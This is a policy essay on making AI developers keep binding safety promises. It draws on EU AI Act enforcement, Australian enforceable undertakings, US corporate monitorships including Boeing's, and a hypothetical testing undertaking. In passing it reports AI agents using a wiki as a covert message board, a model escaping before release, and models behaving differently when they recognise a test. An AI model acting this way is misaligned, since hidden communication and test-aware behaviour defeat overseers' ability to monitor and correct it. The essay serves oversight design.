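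Incident reports are stronger evidence. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Companies had little reason to send the Commission such reports before the AI Act required them. OpenAI's report may have been late, however. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

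By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission had gained the power to demand access to models five weeks earlier, which may have encouraged the companies to agree. But the companies had given American and British government testers access to earlier models without such a law, so they may have been extending an existing practice to another government.

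Summaries of training data are the best test of what a legal duty achieves without the threat of a fine, because few companies had any commercial reason to publish them. Euractiv reported that a year after the duty began, many developers had published only sketchy information or none at all. Some of the gaps were legal, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the Commission found enough missing summaries and unanswered questions to send more than 30 formal requests within a month of gaining the power to do so. If those companies now publish proper summaries, the requests will be the main reason.

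The AI Office says it has also improved developers' safety practices through a year of private talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a way to get companies to assess and reduce risks better. It does not name a company or a practice that changed, though some changes may well have happened. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed after their incidents. Publishing even a summary of the answers would give outsiders their first dated list of such changes.

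## Terms, monitoring and sanctions that make an undertaking hold

Australian law is clearer than the AI Act about what happens when a company breaks a binding promise to a regulator. Australian regulators have accepted such promises for more than thirty years, and researchers have studied whether companies keep them.

### Australia's enforceable undertakings

An enforceable undertaking is a written promise that a company offers to a regulator and that a court can order the company to keep. The competition regulator was the first to gain the power to accept one, in 1993. The legal scholar Marina Nehme later compared 18 federal and state regulators that have this power.

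The competition regulator can accept an undertaking on any matter within its powers, but several workplace safety regulators cannot accept one for the most serious class of offence. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, generally avoids undertakings in cases of fraud or deliberate misconduct, according to the national audit office's (ANAO's) *Administration of Enforceable Undertakings*. Undertakings made up 53 of ASIC's 1,711 enforcement actions from January 2012 to June 2014.

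Most of these regulators publish the undertakings they accept. According to Money Management's *ASIC to offer further detail on EU compliance*, ASIC has also required companies since March 2015 to let it report publicly on their compliance, though it does not release outside experts' full reports.

If a company breaks its undertaking, the regulator can take it to court without proving the original violation. Under the competition law, a judge can order the company to keep its word, hand over what it gained from the breach, compensate victims, or do anything else the judge considers appropriate. But giving up the gain is a weak deterrent by itself, because some breaches go undetected.

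Meta's undertaking over Cambridge Analytica shows how little an enforceable promise may require. In March 2020 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, sued Facebook in its first attempt to obtain a civil penalty. Only 53 people in Australia had installed the personality quiz involved, but it could have requested data on about 311,000 of their friends. After court-ordered mediation, Meta settled in December 2024 by promising a payment programme of A$50 million, or an average of about A$160 each if everyone eligible claimed.

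OAIC's *Meta Platforms, Inc. enforceable undertaking* binds Meta to run the payment programme and supply information about it, and expires when the payments are complete. Meta also states in it that it has made privacy improvements, such as no longer letting an app collect data about a user's friends unless those friends have installed it too, but does not promise to keep them. Facebook had closed the old system by May 2015, more than nine years before the settlement, so the undertaking compensated people without changing Meta's conduct. The OAIC could have asked Meta to turn its statements into promises, as the ACLU did with Clearview's withdrawal from private customers. The lawyers Rountree, Brown and Orazio add that the settlement left important parts of Australian privacy law unresolved.

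### What researchers found

Research on these undertakings relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. The law professor Christine Parker found in 2004 that managers made lasting changes when carrying out an undertaking forced them to understand the harm they had caused and they felt ashamed of it. The results depended on companies checking their own conduct and on the regulator being able to verify their reports. Safe Work Australia's *Effectiveness of WHS interventions by regulators* summarises her study and one by Richard Johnstone and Michelle King on workplace safety in Queensland.

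Johnstone and King described several companies where safety practices had improved, apparently for good. Managers told them that the undertaking's legal force helped them push changes through their own organisations, much as Twitter's staff reportedly used the FTC order to resist their new owner. But in a later posting of the study, Johnstone and King (2015) call their evidence on effectiveness preliminary.

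In New South Wales, consultants surveyed 24 businesses that had given safety undertakings and interviewed 18 whose undertakings were complete or well advanced. Seventeen of the 18 reported lasting improvements, according to SafeWork NSW's *Enforceable Undertakings Program Evaluation* (2020). The commitments were substantial, with a median cost of A$337,290. But the businesses had reason to praise a programme that had spared them prosecution, and the consultants did not compare their injury rates with those of prosecuted companies. Some of the safety regulator's staff also complained that certain undertakings only required what the law already required.

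The safety regulator was also slow. Even after a reform, it took an average of 246 days to decide on an application, long enough for an AI developer to release several models.

The largest study, *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006), looked at compliance systems in general. It surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about 21 measures for complying with competition and consumer law. Nearly half had adopted a quarter of the measures or fewer. While 91% had a system for handling customers' complaints, only 12% had disciplined an employee for breaking their compliance policy in the previous five years. Businesses that the competition regulator had investigated did better on training, management accountability and performance measurement, even after allowing for size and industry. This suggests contact with a regulator matters, but a survey taken at one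 time cannot show how much of the difference the investigation caused.

None of this research shows whether undertakings work better than prosecution. Safe Work Australia's review found no evidence comparing the two.

### Do monitors prevent repeat offending?

American prosecutors have used similar bargains in criminal cases. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but agree to drop it if the company keeps its promises for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge or drop it at the outset. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, has spent years collecting these agreements, and he and a colleague had to sue the government to get some of them.

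In *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, Garrett (2020) counted 497 agreements with organisations from 2001 to 2018. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 27% of these cases and seldom required an outside monitor. The terms could also be vague. In Zarroli's radio report *Not Prosecuting Companies If They Promise To Behave*, Garrett summed up the typical wording as "do some best practices, please."

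Garrett (2023), in *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, told a Senate committee that prosecutors had too often accepted companies' assurances about compliance without testing whether it worked. He wanted judges to supervise prosecutors' agreements with companies and monitors to report publicly, as they do in other areas of government oversight.

The best evidence on monitors comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which examined 193 agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019. About a third of the agreements required a monitor. The study compared how violations, from bribery to pollution, changed at companies with and without one. While the monitor was on site, companies committed 18–25% fewer violations than those without one. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

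Prosecutors were more likely to assign monitors to companies with worse offences, so Gallo and colleagues matched similar companies and agreements, and the result held. They also found that environmental inspections of companies with a monitor did not fall, so reduced scrutiny by regulators is unlikely to explain the result.

Monitors also cost companies roughly 2% of net income in direct expenses, and monitored companies filed fewer patents, even after the monitor left. An AI developer would surely object to this. However, improvements in how managers talked about ethics and compliance lasted longer when monitorships were longer and monitors were more experienced.

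Other evidence on repeat offending is mixed. *Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* linked deferred and non-prosecution agreements to less later crime, but to more regulatory violations than guilty pleas. *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, found that 15% of the Justice Department's agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders, but that figure cannot show whether convictions would have worked better.

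### Boeing's broken agreement

The Boeing case comes closest to a negotiated agreement over the safety of a complex technology. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about flight-control software involved in both crashes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
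| 7 January 2021 | Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, mostly compensation for airlines. It promised a better programme for preventing fraud, with regular reports to the Justice Department but no independent monitor |
| 5 January 2024 | A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, two days before the three years ended |
| 14 May 2024 | The department told a federal court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing disagreed |
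| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor for three years |
| 5 December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and overseeing the monitor |
| May 2025 | The department replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of a monitor |
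| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the charge. He doubted that this served the public but concluded that he could not prevent it |

The department said it had not required a monitor in 2021 because the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not taken part. A monitor might have noticed the weak compliance programme earlier, but would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. The panel came off because workers had not refitted four bolts. The agreement was about fraud, and an expert on fraud controls would have had little reason to inspect the bolts.

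General Motors accepted a monitor in its own 2015 agreement, after concealing a defect that Garrett (2020) links to more than a hundred deaths. The agreement ended in 2018 without a finding of breach. One success and one failure are too few to show what difference a monitor made, but GM's monitor at least examined how the company handled safety defects.

Boeing's agreement also shows that a severe threat can be hard to carry out. Boeing is one of the world's two main makers of large airliners and a major military supplier, and a conviction could have jeopardised its government contracts. When the department found a breach, it negotiated again. The FAA had a more usable tool in its power to limit production. After the blowout it limited the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025. The limit directly restricted Boeing's revenue, and the FAA could relax it as quality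 improved.

The comparison with AI has limits. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and an inspector can see whether a bolt is missing. No American agency approves AI models in this way, and experts disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe. Developers also change their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft. AI is easier to control in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, provided nobody else has copied the weights.

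### A sample undertaking

Suppose the developer from the deterrence example, which gains $100 million for each month it releases a model early, promises to complete a set of dangerous-capability tests before release. All the terms and numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Term | What the developer promises | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No release until it has run 300 listed tasks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, ten times each, with safeguards off, and the monitor has confirmed this in writing | The developer cuts testing short and calls it adequate |
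| Alarming results | 30 days' notice to the authority if the model completes more than 20% of the hardest tasks | The developer finishes the tests, then releases a dangerous model anyway |
| Versions covered | Every model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It repeats the tests if a later version has 5% more training, new tools, or a score five points higher on a short screening test | The developer tests one version and releases another |
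| Internal use | Until the tests are complete, the model runs only on an isolated network, even for the developer's own staff | The model escapes before its release, as OpenAI's did |
| Monitor's access | The same access to the model, logs and raw results as the developer's safety team, and the right to rerun any test without warning | The monitor relies on what managers say, like the FTC's early privacy assessors |
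| Publication | The full undertaking at once, and a summary of the monitor's findings within 30 days of each release, without details that would help attackers | Outsiders cannot tell what the promise covers or whether the developer kept it |
| Daily penalty | $5 million for each day of forbidden release or use, with a minimum of $100 million | Breaking the promise is profitable |
| Revision | A review every six months, and whenever a model completes 90% of the tasks. The authority chooses new tests within 30 days, and the old ones apply until then | The tests become too easy, or the developer delays new ones by arguing about them |
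| End date | Three years, plus any time spent in breach, with surprise checks throughout the final year | The duty outlives its purpose, or conduct slips as the monitor prepares to leave |

The monitor can measure the trigger by counting completed tests. The model does not have to pass them, since the developer and the authority may not agree in advance on what score is safe. The 30 days' notice gives the authority time to seek an interim measure if the results are alarming.

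The expected cost of the daily penalty has to exceed the gain from early release, about $3.3 million a day. Suppose that, if the monitor has good access, there is an 80% chance that the developer has to pay, one year later. At a 10% discount rate, a $5 million penalty then has an expected cost of about $3.6 million, slightly more than the gain. If weaker monitoring cut the chance to 50%, the expected cost would fall to about $2.3 million and the developer would profit from breaking its promise. With the 25% chance and four-year delay from the original example, the penalty would have to be about $19.5 million a day.

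The minimum payment is meant to deter short breaches that would be profitable under daily penalties alone. If the developer earned $60 million in the first week after a launch, seven days of penalties would cost it only $35 million. A $100 million minimum has an expected cost of about $73 million, so even a one-week breach would lose money.

The developer would have reason to sign if the tests take six weeks. That delay costs about $140 million, less than the $174 million it expected to lose by refusing a deal when it faced only a fine and legal fees. But repeated tests and further delays could use up the difference, so the authority might also need to threaten an interim measure. It would need clear legal power to impose the penalty, perhaps through a court order that sets the daily sum in advance.

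### Can the monitor be independent?

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

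The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the payment source alone is unknown. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. Still, the results suggest that company money is less of a problem if the company does not control it. In the sample undertaking, the authority should choose the monitor, set the fee in advance and pay it from an account that the developer funds. Under the White House accord, by contrast, developers hire their own auditors.

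Requiring the authority to approve the independent expert is a weaker safeguard, but it can affect who is appointed. The Australian audit office found that 13 of the 30 Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) undertakings that required an independent expert did not provide for ASIC to approve the expert, the terms of reference or both. In the ten cases where ASIC had documented its assessment of an expert, it rejected the company's first choice four times. The audit office also found that ASIC did not measure whether its undertakings worked.

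Monitors in AI will also struggle to be independent of developers because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. Barring monitors from working for the developer for a year before and after the monitorship would help, though it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

### What tests and regulators can miss

Even honest tests can miss dangers. Suppose 100 of the 300 tasks concern escape from human control, and the model never tries to escape in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model doing a million similar tasks a day could still try to escape about 3,000 times a day. The real risk may be higher, because users will give the model tasks the testers did not imagine, and some models behave differently when they recognise a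 test.

The undertaking can guarantee that the developer looked for certain dangers, but not that the model is safe. A stronger version would also require the developer to report serious incidents after release and to limit access until it had investigated them. The public summary should name the dangers that the tests did not cover, so that customers do not take completed testing as proof of safety.

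The shortage of technical staff at regulators is harder to solve with better wording. The authority can easily check that a report arrived on time, but it needs experts to choose new tests or notice when a monitor has done poor work. For the sample undertaking, a team of ten engineers like those on Microsoft's technical committee, at $500,000 each, would cost $5 million a year, the same as one day's penalty. The developer could pay for the team, but the authority would still need a few experts of its own to supervise it. An authority that cannot hire them should ask for simpler promises that it can check, such as a fixed delay or a ban on connecting untested models to the internet.
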